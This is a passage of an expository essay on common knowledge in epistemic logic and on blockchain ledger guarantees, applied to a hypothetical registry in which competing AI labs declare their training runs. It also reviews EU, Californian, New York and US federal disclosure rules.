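Suppose a registry does provide Δ-□-common knowledge, with Δ again equal to one day. Labs A, B and C are the founders. The last column shows which labs are certain to know about the declaration that Lab A posts on February 1.

| Date | Event | $\mathcal{A}$ | $\mathcal{H}$ | Certain to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, noon | Lab A posts its declaration | A, B, C | A, B, C | A |
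| February 2, noon | Δ has passed | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| March 10 | Lab D joins | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| May 5 | Lab B leaves | A, C, D | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| June 20 | Lab C sends Labs A and D conflicting versions of a new entry | A, C, D | A, D | A, D |

Lab D knows about the declaration as soon as it becomes a member. It also knows that, from March 11 at the latest, every honest member will know about the declaration. Lab A has the same assurance about Lab D, even if Lab A has not yet heard of Lab D, because the guarantee covers every honest member.

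For the same reason, the guarantee does not let Lab A be sure that any specific other lab knows about a declaration. On June 20, Lab A has seen only one of Lab C's two versions and notices nothing wrong. It can still be sure that every honest lab knows about the February declaration, but not that Lab C does. Even in April, when Lab C was honest, Lab A could conclude from the guarantee only that Lab C, if honest, knew about the declaration.

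Once Lab B leaves, the guarantee no longer covers it. Its staff will remember the February declaration and may keep an old copy of the registry, but nothing ensures that they see entries posted after May 5. In the model, a lab outside the system has no local state, so the formula "Lab B knows $\varphi$" is true for every $\varphi$, including false ones, and is therefore useless. Lab B may well continue training models. If the remaining members want it to see their declarations for a while longer, they could require departing labs to give several months' notice and remain members until the notice period ends.

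Lab C is still a member, but it will remain outside $\mathcal{H}$ for as long as it belongs to the group, even if it follows every rule from June 21 onwards. The same applies to a lab whose server once failed to relay a required entry. Members can drop out of $\mathcal{H}$ and cannot return, so only newcomers can replenish it. The founders would therefore have good reason to write the protocol so that an ordinary outage is not a violation. They would also have to decide whether a lab can clear its record by leaving and rejoining, since honesty counts from the date of joining.

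Other definitions treat a lapse differently. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) uses the same conditional form of belief for systems in which faulty agents can recover. Moses and Tuttle's main set is stricter than $\mathcal{H}$, because a processor that fails at any time in a history counts as faulty throughout it. By that standard, Lab C's June lapse would have put it outside the set even in February, and the guarantee would never have covered it.

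Suppose that in August the servers of Labs A and D both skip a required check, leaving $\mathcal{H}$ empty. "Every honest lab knows $\varphi$" is now true for every $\varphi$, because there is no honest lab to be an exception. It is therefore common knowledge among the honest labs both that Lab A posted a declaration in February and that it did not. Moses and Tuttle's version of $C_S$ removes the contradiction by also requiring $\varphi$ to be true, but with no honest labs, $C_S\varphi$ means only that $\varphi$ is true. A guarantee to the honest labs is useful only if there is separate reason to think that some exist. If an honest Lab E joined in September, the guarantee would require it to have the full record, which it would have to get from labs that had all broken the protocol.

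### Named groups and described groups

Logicians have other ways to handle a group without listing its members. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) extends a logic that Grove and Halpern introduced in 1993. The logic attaches knowledge to names such as "trolls", and who has a name can vary from one situation to another. People may be unsure who else has a name, or whether they have it themselves.

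In one of their examples, two people are the only supporters of Donald Trump. It is common knowledge among Trump supporters that he was impeached, defeated at the polls or both, but it is not common knowledge between the same two people identified by name. When they are identified by name, their doubts count even in situations where one of them is not a supporter. Similarly, a fact can be common knowledge among the honest labs without being common knowledge between Labs A and D, even when A and D are the only honest labs.

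This logic allows doubt about membership, but "everyone with the name knows $\varphi$" still requires each of them to know $\varphi$ outright, not just conditionally on being a member. Lab C could not rule out a fault in its own signature check, so it would fail that requirement, and the entry would not be common knowledge among the honest labs. Bílková and her coauthors give a complete set of axioms for their version of common knowledge and conjecture that similar axioms would work for Moses and Tuttle's.

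Humml and Schröder (2023), in *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups*, define groups by a property, as in "it is common knowledge among economists". They assume a group has the same members in every situation, so nobody can be in doubt about who belongs. This restriction lets them give a complete set of axioms and a procedure that decides whether any formula can be true, in time that grows at most exponentially with the formula's length.

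| Approach | Can membership be in doubt? | Whose doubts count? | If the group is empty, $C\varphi$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and Tuttle | yes | a member's, about situations in which it is still a member | true when $\varphi$ is |
| Halpern and Pass | yes | the same | always true |
| Bílková and colleagues | yes | a member's, about any situation | always true |
| Humml and Schröder | no | a member's, about any situation | true when $\varphi$ is |

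Humml and Schröder's logic would suit a group such as "the labs that signed the founding agreement", if the list of signatories is public and closed. It cannot represent $\mathcal{A}$, which changes as labs come and go, or $\mathcal{H}$, whose membership the labs are unsure of. The conditional definition is the right one for $\mathcal{H}$, because otherwise an honest lab's doubts about its own software could prevent common knowledge of an entry that every honest lab has received.

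## What a blockchain makes commonly known

A blockchain is a shared ledger that people can keep together without knowing who else is keeping it. Halpern and Pass showed that its honest members have Δ-□-common knowledge of what is in one another's copies, except for the last few entries. This is the form of common knowledge that allows for both delay and newcomers.

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, published the best-known design in 2008. Each participant keeps a copy of the ledger as a chain of *blocks*. Each block contains entries, the hash of the previous block and the solution to a puzzle. Finding a solution takes an enormous number of random guesses, but anyone can check a solution immediately. Participants called *miners* look for solutions. A miner who finds one adds a block to the chain and sends the longer chain to everyone else, and anyone who receives a chain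 longer than their own switches to it.

To change an old entry, an attacker would have to solve the puzzles again for its block and every later one, because each block contains the hash of the one before. The newest blocks are less secure because two miners sometimes solve the puzzle at almost the same time, leaving honest participants with chains that end differently for a while. When one of those chains gets ahead, everyone switches to it and drops the other chain's last block. Participants therefore wait until several more blocks have followed an entry before they rely on it. To keep the counting simple, we assume from here on that each block holds one entry.

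### Consistency and growth

Let $L_i(m)$ be member $i$'s copy of the ledger at time $m$, and let $\lvert L_i(m)\rvert$ be the number of entries in it. A *T-prefix* of a ledger is any opening part that leaves out at least the last T entries. For example, the longest 6-prefix of a ledger with 106 entries is its first 100 entries.

Halpern and Pass define three conditions on a run. In each, $i$ is any member honest at time $m$, and $j$ is any member honest at time $m'$.

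| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| T-consistency | If $X$ is a T-prefix of $L_i(m)$ and $m' \ge m$, then $X$ is a prefix of $L_j(m')$ |
| Δ-weak growth | If $m' \ge m+\Delta$, then $\lvert L_j(m')\rvert \ge \lvert L_i(m)\rvert$ |
| T-Δ-acceptability | If $X$ is a T-prefix of $L_i(m)$ and $m' \ge m+\Delta$, then $X$ is a T-prefix of $L_j(m')$ |

Under T-consistency, once T entries follow an entry in one honest copy, every honest copy has that entry in the same place from then on. Δ-weak growth requires only that, within Δ, the shortest honest copy becomes at least as long as the longest one is now.

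Together, the two conditions imply T-Δ-acceptability. Consistency means that $j$'s copy starts with $X$, and growth means that this copy is at least as long as $i$'s was, so at least T entries follow $X$ there too. The converse does not hold. Suppose Lab A's copy has 106 entries, Lab B's has 103, and the two disagree about entry 100. T-consistency with T = 6 forbids this, but T-Δ-acceptability allows it if Lab B switches to Lab A's version within Δ.

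Consistency alone is not enough for common knowledge. Suppose the copies are consistent, and Lab A's has 106 entries while Lab B's has 103. By consistency, Lab B already has entry 100 and will never lose it. But Lab B cannot tell from its own copy that entry 100 is permanent, because only three entries follow it. As far as Lab B knows, a longer chain could still replace that entry.

If Lab B's copy then stopped growing, Lab B would have entry 100 but could never rely on it or learn that Lab A could. Lab A would know that every honest lab has the entry, but not that every honest lab knows the entry is permanent. Weak growth prevents this by guaranteeing that Lab B's copy will also have 106 entries within Δ.

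### The theorem

Halpern and Pass prove, in their Theorem 5.2, that a protocol is T-Δ-acceptable exactly when the following formula is true at every point, for every member and every ledger $X$:

$$I \in \mathcal{H} \,\wedge\, T\text{-prefix}(X,L) \;\Rightarrow\; C_{\mathcal{H}}^{\bigcirc^{\Delta}\square}\big(T\text{-prefix}(X,L)\big)$$

If I am honest and $X$ is a T-prefix of my ledger, then the honest members have Δ-□-common knowledge that $X$ is a T-prefix of "my" ledger. A protocol here comes with assumptions about the network and about what dishonest members can do, and it may be acceptable under some assumptions but not others.

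Lab A sees that $X$ is a T-prefix of Lab A's copy, and Lab B will see that $X$ is a T-prefix of Lab B's copy. Those are different facts, but common knowledge has to be about a single one. Halpern and Pass therefore use a statement worded with "I" and "my", whose truth depends on who is considering it, as well as on the run and the time. In the same way, everyone on a train can know "I have a ticket", each about a different ticket.

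To see why the theorem is true, suppose that the protocol is acceptable and that Lab A is honest and has $X$ in its T-prefix. Once Δ has passed, every honest lab has $X$ in its own T-prefix. Each lab can read its own copy, so every honest lab also knows that it has $X$ in its T-prefix, which gives the first level of common knowledge.

At any of those later moments, Lab B, if honest, is in the position that Lab A was in at the start, so the same argument applies to it. Lab B can work this out from its own copy and the rules of the protocol, so it knows that, if it is honest, every honest lab will know within a further Δ that $X$ is in its T-prefix, and will go on knowing it. This gives the second level, and repeating the argument gives all the rest.

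Halpern and Pass turn the repetition into an induction rule. Suppose that whenever a fact holds, every honest member will know it after Δ and from then on. Then whenever the fact holds, it is Δ-□-common knowledge. The rule requires the fact that members come to know to be the same as the fact that held at the start, and the word "my" ensures that it is. The converse needs only the first level of knowledge. If an honest lab knows that $X$ is in its T-prefix provided that it is honest, then $X$ is there, which implies acceptability.

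Lab B could reason about the other labs only because it knew what protocol they were following. Halpern and Pass assume this knowledge, since their set of possible runs contains only histories in which honest members follow the same protocol. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves that such an assumption is necessary in a small example. Two agents have the inputs 0 and 1, both inputs are common knowledge, and one agent must choose between them. Her choice cannot become common knowledge unless her strategy is already common knowledge.

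### Entry 100 on a Monday

Let T be 6 and Δ be four hours. The table continues the example of entry 100 and shows how many entries each lab's copy has. All the labs are honest, and Lab D joins at 5 pm.

| Monday | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Labs with entry 100 in their 6-prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 am | 105 | 102 | 101 | – | none |
| noon | 106 | 103 | 101 | – | A |
| 2 pm | 107 | 106 | 104 | – | A, B |
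| 4 pm | 108 | 107 | 106 | – | A, B, C |
| 5 pm | 109 | 108 | 107 | 107 | A, B, C, D |

At 11 am, Lab A cannot yet rely on entry 100, because only five entries follow it. The sixth arrives at noon. From 4 pm onwards, every lab that is an honest member at that time will have the first 100 entries in its own 6-prefix, and Lab A can count on this without seeing any other lab's copy.

Lab B reaches 106 entries at 2 pm. It does not know that Lab A got there at noon, so it cannot be sure until 6 pm that all the other labs have 106 entries. Lab A has to allow for a lab that gets there as late as 4 pm, so it cannot be sure until 8 pm that all the others know this too. The deadlines for successive levels of knowledge are therefore 4 pm, 8 pm, midnight and so on, and the tenth is 4 am on Wednesday.

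As in the earlier example of an undated declaration, the labs gain levels of knowledge one at a time and never finish. But here each level of Δ-□-common knowledge includes its own four-hour allowance, so all the levels, with their deadlines, are already true at noon on Monday.

Four hours would be very slow for Bitcoin, where a new block usually reaches the other miners within seconds. *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*, by Pass, Seeman and shelat, points out that Nakamoto's protocol satisfies weak growth trivially, because honest miners switch to any longer chain they receive. Δ is then the longest time a message can take to arrive. Most of the waiting is for the six later blocks, which take about an hour at Bitcoin's average of one block every ten minutes.

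### When the guarantee is only probable

Nakamoto's protocol does not guarantee T-consistency. An attacker with a tenth of the computing power will occasionally have a lucky streak and find more blocks than everyone else combined, and a long enough streak can reverse an entry that honest members thought was settled. In 2017, Halpern and Pass knew of no blockchain protocol that was T-Δ-acceptable without exception.

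Open membership makes agreement depend partly on chance. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) proves that every agreement protocol that uses no randomness and has no information about who is currently taking part has a possible history in which the honest participants never finish, even if the faulty participants are few and only delay messages or crash. When the protocol has a list of the current participants and the honest ones are all present, a protocol without randomness can keep the copies of the ledger in step, as long as dishonest participants hold less than a third of the voting power.

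To extend their theorem to protocols that usually work, Halpern and Pass add a statement called *acc*, which is either true of a whole run or false of it. We can read it as "this run is T-Δ-acceptable". They then make each member's knowledge conditional on it:

$$B_i^{\mathcal{H},acc}\varphi = K_i(i\in\mathcal{H} \wedge acc \Rightarrow \varphi)$$

Lab B might know, for example, that if it is honest and nothing has gone wrong in this run, every honest lab will soon have entry 100 in its 6-prefix. The idea comes from *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge* (Moses and Shoham, 1993), which proposed treating belief as knowledge relative to assumptions.

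A protocol is *T-Δ-ε-acceptable* if its T-Δ-acceptable runs have a total probability of at least 1−ε, whatever the attacker does. By Theorem 6.3, a protocol has this property exactly when we can choose the set of runs where *acc* is true so that two conditions hold. First, the probability of *acc* at the start is at least 1−ε. Second, whenever *acc* is true and an honest member has $X$ in its T-prefix, the honest members have Δ-□-common knowledge that $X$ is in "my" T-prefix, with the knowledge at every level conditional on *acc*.

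Making one condition easier to satisfy makes the other harder, so a clever choice of *acc* cannot by itself satisfy both. If *acc* is false of every run, the common-knowledge condition holds trivially, but *acc* has probability 0. An *acc* that is true of every run has probability 1, but the common-knowledge condition then fails in any run where an entry that one honest lab relied on goes missing from another's copy.

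The figure 1−ε is a probability over whole runs, assessed before they begin. It is not how confident Lab A should be at noon on Monday, because by then Lab A has seen things. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, and Lab A notices two rival chains staying level for an hour. Suppose also that this happens in every bad run but in only one good run in 100. The probability that the run is bad is now

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

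Such worrying evidence must be rare. Lab A's probability of a bad run, averaged over everything it might have seen by noon, must equal 1 in 1,000, so the chance that this probability is 10% or more is at most 1%. In the worst case, Lab A sees a settled entry disappear from its own copy. It then knows that *acc* is false, which makes "if *acc*, then $\varphi$" true for every $\varphi$, so its conditional knowledge no longer tells it whether $\varphi$ is true.

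Halpern and Pass require 1−ε for each attacker strategy separately, rather than on average across strategies. They group the runs by strategy and assign probabilities only within each group, so they never assign a probability to the attacker's choice of strategy. If the best possible attack spoils one run in 300, then ε must be at least 1/300, even if everybody thinks an attack is unlikely. This suits a group of rivals, because they don't need to agree on how likely any of them is to attack the ledger.

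### How small ε can be

Bitcoin users commonly accept a payment once five more blocks follow the one that contains it. Guo and Ren (2022), in *Bitcoin's Latency-Security Analysis Made Simple*, calculated that an attacker with 10% of the mining power, using the best attack, could reverse such a payment with a probability between 0.11% and 0.35%. They assumed one block every ten minutes on average and network delays of at most ten seconds. Doger and Ulukus (2022), in *Refined Bitcoin Security-Latency Under Network Delay*, narrowed the range to between 0.112% and 0.177%.

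The upper figures cover every possible attack strategy. Guo and Ren derived theirs from a modified version of the protocol that gives some of the honest miners' blocks to the attacker, which can only help the attacker. They proved that no attack on this version does better than secretly building a rival chain without the payment and publishing it once it is long enough.

They also give a looser bound that shows more clearly how waiting helps. If users wait for $k$ blocks, counting the one with the payment, the probability of a reversal is at most

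$$\left(2+2\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right)\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)^{k}$$

where $p$ is the honest share of the mining power, reduced slightly to allow for network delay, and must be more than one-half. Each extra block multiplies the bound by $4p(1-p)$. This is about 0.41 if the attacker has 10% of the power and about 0.77 if it has 25%, so the stronger attacker calls for a wait of 20 blocks to get protection similar to that of the six-block rule. As the attacker's share approaches one-half, the factor approaches 1 and waiting hardly helps.

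These figures are for a single payment, but *acc* covers everything that happens in a run. With 1,000 entries, an error of up to 0.35% each adds up to a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A longer wait fixes this. Li, Guo and Ren (2020), in *Close Latency-Security Trade-off for the Nakamoto Consensus*, found that waiting ten hours brings the error below one in a billion, again with a 10% attacker. The chance of losing any of 1,000 given entries is then below one in a million.

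No fixed wait is long enough for a ledger that runs forever because, as Li and colleagues point out, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually reverse some confirmed block with probability 1. The runs in Halpern and Pass's model never end, so for Nakamoto's protocol with a fixed T, a persistent attacker would push ε to 1. A small ε makes sense only for a ledger with a limited lifetime, and T has to increase with that lifetime.

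### The honest majority

Pass and colleagues proved that Nakamoto's protocol is consistent if honest miners have enough of the computing power. They divide time into short rounds. Let α be the probability that at least one honest miner solves the puzzle in a given round, β the average number of solutions the attacker finds in a round, and Δ the longest network delay, in rounds. If, for some δ greater than zero,

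$$\alpha\bigl(1-2(\Delta+1)\alpha\bigr) \ge (1+\delta)\beta,$$

then the probability that T-consistency fails shrinks exponentially as T grows. The bracket on the left is a discount for the work that honest miners waste when they have not yet heard about one another's blocks.

The proof relies on moments when all the honest miners will agree unless an attacker interferes. Suppose one honest miner finds a block, and no other honest miner finds one during the Δ rounds before it or the Δ rounds after. By the end, everyone has received this block, and all the honest miners have switched to the longest chain, which contains it. An attacker can prevent this only by publishing a block of its own. Pass and colleagues show that over a long enough period such moments outnumber the attacker's blocks, so the honest miners agree in at least one of them.

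With ten-minute blocks and ten-second delays, the condition allows an attacker up to 49.57% of the computing power. The best attack that Pass and colleagues found works above 49.79%, so the limit can't be much higher. If delays can last a minute, the limit falls to 47.2%.

Much longer delays can let even a weak attacker replace the whole ledger. An attacker with 1% of the mining power finds a block about every 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Suppose it can also delay messages between honest miners for slightly longer than that. If the honest miners are many and small, each works alone during the delay and is unlikely to find more than one block before hearing from the others, so the honest chain grows by about one block per delay. The attacker's chain grows slightly faster and eventually becomes the longer one.

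The condition applies to computing power, not the number of members, so if one of five members has 60% of the power and breaks the rules, the guarantee fails even though the other four are honest. The guarantee also depends on using computation for the puzzles. *On the (in)security of Proofs-of-Space based Longest-Chain Blockchains* (2025) proves that no chain that uses storage space in place of computing power stays secure while participants come and go, unless its designers make further assumptions.

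Newcomers get the protection that □ requires partly by definition, because Pass and colleagues count a new participant as honest only once it has joined the network and downloaded the longest chain. Under this definition, the 23 hours that Lab D spent with an empty copy in an earlier example would not count against a protocol, though Lab D would still have to avoid relying on its copy during that time.

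### Putting the probability inside the knowledge

Halpern and Pass use a single probability at the start, then full knowledge conditional on the run being good. *Probabilistic Consensus of the Blockchain Protocol* (Marinković, Glavan and colleagues) puts a probability into every level of knowledge. In its logic, $E_s\varphi$ means that every member knows that its own probability for $\varphi$ is at least $s$. Stacking these levels gives $C_s\varphi$, a form of common *p*-belief.

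Their result concerns an entry $z$ rounds deep in the ledger. If $f$ is the probability that the chain forks in a given round, the members have $C_s$ that everyone has accepted the entry, where $s = 1-f^z$. If one round in ten produces a fork, six rounds give a probability of 0.999999 at every level.

This is far better than the six-block figures for Bitcoin, but only because the assumptions are much more favorable. Marinković and colleagues assume that every member is honest and that messages travel much faster than miners find blocks. They also take the probability $1-f^z$ as an axiom, whereas Pass and colleagues proved their bound against an attacker. An earlier version of the logic, in *A temporal epistemic logic with a non-rigid set of agents* (Marinkovic, Glavan and colleagues, 2019), had no probabilities and assumed that every fork ends after a fixed number of rounds.

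The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes only that one member has accepted the entry, but the proof reaches the higher levels by assuming that every active member has accepted it. The stronger assumption is needed because if Labs A and C had accepted rival versions of entry 100, each would give a high probability to its own version, and they would not share a high probability for either.

Still, the operator $C_s$ describes how confident each member is now and how confident each is about the others, which members would want to know. Theorem 6.3 does not provide this directly, because its probability applies to the start of the run.

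### Signing a contract

Halpern and Pass use a game to test whether Δ-□-common knowledge is enough to act on. Two players each decide when to sign a contract, and they want to sign only if some event appears in the ledger. Suppose Labs A and B have agreed to build a data center together if Lab C pays a deposit, and the ledger will record the payment. A judge, who keeps an honest copy of the ledger, decides whether they signed in time. The time allowed, $\tilde\Delta$, is at least 2Δ. With Δ at four hours, it can be eight hours.

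| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both labs sign within eight hours of the deposit's first appearing in the judge's T-prefix | high for both |
| One lab signs and the other does not | −∞ for the signer, 0 for the other |
| A lab signs, but the deposit does not appear in the judge's T-prefix within eight hours | −∞ for that lab |
| Neither lab signs | 0 for both |

Suppose each lab signs as soon as the deposit appears in its own T-prefix, and that this happens for Lab A at noon. Lab B and the judge will see it there by 4 pm. Neither of them can have seen it before 8 am, because Lab A would then have seen it before noon. The two labs therefore sign within four hours of each other, and each signs within four hours of the deposit's appearing in the judge's T-prefix. If Lab B follows this rule, Lab A can do no better than to follow it too, which makes the rule a Nash equilibrium. (Never signing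 is another one, since a lab that expects the other not to sign should not sign either.)

This level of knowledge is also necessary if the way the labs sign does not affect what they know about the deposit and if, until the deposit arrives, each lab thinks it might never come. Under these assumptions, any ledger that lets the labs sign safely whenever the deposit arrives must give them this level of knowledge.

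Halpern and Pass analyze the game for a ledger that never fails. If a lab's possible loss is infinite, any positive chance of failure ε makes signing worse than doing nothing. If the loss is finite, the rule can still work. With a 0.35% chance that signing goes wrong, signing is worth it as long as the possible loss is less than about 285 times the gain.

If the labs instead sign by posting signed copies to the ledger, and the judge checks whether both copies appear there in time, the labs need *liveness* as well as consistency and growth. Liveness guarantees that an honest member's entry will appear within some known time. Without it, a ledger could satisfy consistency and growth while leaving out everything that Lab B tried to post.

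Pass and colleagues derive a form of liveness from the share of blocks that honest miners contribute. An attacker can reduce that share by holding back its own blocks and publishing them when they will displace honest ones. But if the attacker has a fraction $\rho$ of the computing power, honest miners still contribute about $1-\rho/(1-\rho)$ of the blocks, which is half when the attacker has one-third of the power and about 4% when it has 49%. An entry is then sure to get in if all the honest miners are trying to add it, so Lab B would have to get its signed copy to the other honest miners, and they would have to include it.

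*Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* (2026) proves that if honest miners find blocks faster than the attacker does, the chain will contain infinitely many honest blocks with probability 1. But it adds that, because block space is limited, an attacker could still keep a particular transaction out by flooding every honest block with others.

Another version of the game measures the deadline in entries instead of hours, so it needs an upper limit on how fast the ledger grows. Suppose the contract must appear within 50 entries of the deposit, and liveness guarantees that a signed copy will appear within three hours. If the ledger never grows by more than ten entries an hour, at most 30 entries will get in first, and the labs will meet the deadline. If it can grow by 30 an hour, 90 entries might get in first, and the labs could miss the deadline even though they posted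 promptly. Pass and colleagues prove that Nakamoto's protocol has an upper limit, and note that a chain with both lower and upper limits on its growth can serve as a rough clock.

Once the ledger's contents determine whether the labs have signed, the labs no longer need the judge. Each can check its own copy, and a successful signing becomes Δ-common knowledge like any other entry. If labs that join later must also accept that the contract is in force, the original two need the stronger Δ-□ form.

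### The contents of the record, among the honest

Both theorems concern the fact "$X$ is a T-prefix of my ledger", and the proof requires that a lab can check this fact by reading its own copy. Suppose Lab C declares in entry 100 that it plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The honest labs can have common knowledge, in the Δ-□ sense, that the entry gives this number. But no lab can tell from its copy whether the number is correct, so the proof's induction cannot begin for the actual size of the run.

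The theorems do not identify the honest labs either. The honest-majority condition is about total computing power, so Lab A could be certain that honest members have 90% of the power and still not know whether Lab C is honest. "Honest" also means only what van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, calls "not yet failed", so a lab that plans to start forging entries tomorrow still counts as honest today.

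## A registry kept by competing AI developers

As of December 2026, AI developers keep no shared registry of their training runs, though they disclose some information about their models to governments and other information to the public. An easy first test of each disclosure is whether it creates even *mutual knowledge* (written $E$ earlier), which means that every lab knows the disclosed fact.

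### What developers declare now, and who sees it

The closest equivalent to a training-run declaration is a notice under the European Union's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

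The Commission must protect any trade secrets in the notice. It must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but the list need not give the date or size of a training run. If Lab A notified the Commission of its hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Lab B might not learn of the run until the model appeared on the list. Such notices would give the Commission much of the information the labs want about one another. If it published each notice with its date, it would be running a registry for developers that sell in Europe.

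California's SB 53, in force since January, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model. The report includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The report is public, so rivals can learn about the model and know that the others can too, but perhaps months after the training run. The developer need not disclose how much compute the run used.

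A developer that keeps a model for its own use does not have to publish such a report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They submit it confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts it from public-records requests. State officials could therefore know of a model that rivals have not heard of. Rivals also have no part in checking the evidence that companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to check it.

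New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't cover its training runs. Registration had opened by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California; these reports are also confidential.

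However, New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The founders of a registry could use it to identify large developers that had not joined. The act also lets the state office consider additional reporting requirements, which might one day cover training runs.

No federal rule makes developers declare a training run. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required them to report planned and current training above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and can let the government examine it for up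 to 30 days before other trusted partners get access.

Whether a model is covered depends on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold is classified. Government access comes with nondisclosure terms. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House also decided not to publish the resulting framework, leaving the details to a select group of companies. Under such a scheme, Lab A could learn that its own model is covered without finding out whether Lab B has asked. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

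### The September accord and Anthropic's delay

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

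Basu describes the executives crowded around a single table. Much like the conference call in the earlier example, such a meeting gives the six companies, for practical purposes, common knowledge of what they promised. In December they added dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to convene its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

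Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. A rival might learn that Lab A has hired an auditor, but the published terms give the rival no right to see the auditor's findings. Because the accord concerns safety controls, a company could also keep every promise in it without telling anyone about a training run.

More rules may follow. The charter that the administration's AI task force adopted on October 15 gives it until about mid-February to finish. The task force has commissioned a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told labs to report incidents, but incident reports would not cover training runs that go smoothly.

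Anthropic's announcement of November 30 comes closer to a registry entry than anything in the accord. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The announcement was public, so rival labs can easily have common knowledge that Anthropic made it. But the announcement alone cannot give them common knowledge of the delay, because it shows them only what Anthropic said.

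| Disclosure | Who receives it | What rivals learn about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice | European Commission | Nothing directly; the model may later appear on a public list |
| California transparency report | The public | That a model exists, once the developer releases it |
| California internal-use summary | State officials | Nothing |
| New York statement, from January 2027 | State officials, who publish a list of filers | Nothing |
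| Federal review scheme | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| Auditor's report under the accord | The company's own board | Nothing |
| Anthropic's delay | The public | That Anthropic says pretraining will wait until January |

### An open blockchain

The simplest registry would be a web page run by one organization that every lab trusted. Rivals in different countries might never agree on an organization, and hackers or a government could tamper with the page. A dishonest operator could also show Lab A one version and Lab B another, and each would look complete. An open blockchain, a ledger that members vote on, and a log that outsiders watch each deal with this problem differently.

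Anyone can join or leave a blockchain like Bitcoin's without permission, and the record is safe as long as honest miners have enough of the computing power. The labs don't need this openness because they already know who the members are. If they ran a small chain of their own, any lab or outsider could rewrite it by buying or renting more mining power than the honest members had. In August 2020, attackers replaced thousands of blocks of Ethereum Classic, a smaller cryptocurrency, apparently using rented power.

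The labs could avoid this by using a large existing chain. Lab A would put the hash of its declaration in a Bitcoin transaction and send the declaration itself to the other labs. Bitcoin's miners would then protect the date and the hash. But anyone can post a hash to Bitcoin, so the labs would still need an agreed list of which digital keys belong to which members, and someone to keep it up to date.

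Honest participants can disagree for a while about the newest blocks. Worse, an attacker that controls all of Lab B's internet connections could hide the real chain and show Lab B a private one. An attacker with little mining power would add blocks far more slowly than the real chain does, so Lab B would notice if it tracked the time between blocks.

### A ledger that the labs vote on

If the registry's members are known, they don't need mining. They can use a *Byzantine agreement* protocol, in which they vote on each entry and the honest members' copies stay in agreement even if some members lie or otherwise break the protocol. Tolerating $f$ such members requires at least $3f+1$ members in total. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved this bound in 1980 for messages without signatures. It also holds for signed messages when the network may be slow for an unknown length of time.

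Three labs are too few. Suppose Lab A is dishonest and any of the three might go offline. Because the ledger can't wait for all three votes, two must be enough. Lab A sends one version of an entry to Lab B and a conflicting version to Lab C, and votes for both. The connection between B and C is slow. Lab B sees two votes for the first version, its own and A's, and accepts it. Lab C accepts the second version in the same way.

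For a larger group, let $n$ be the number of members and $q$ the number of votes that an entry needs. The members have to satisfy two conditions:

$$q \le n-f \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q-n \ge f+1$$

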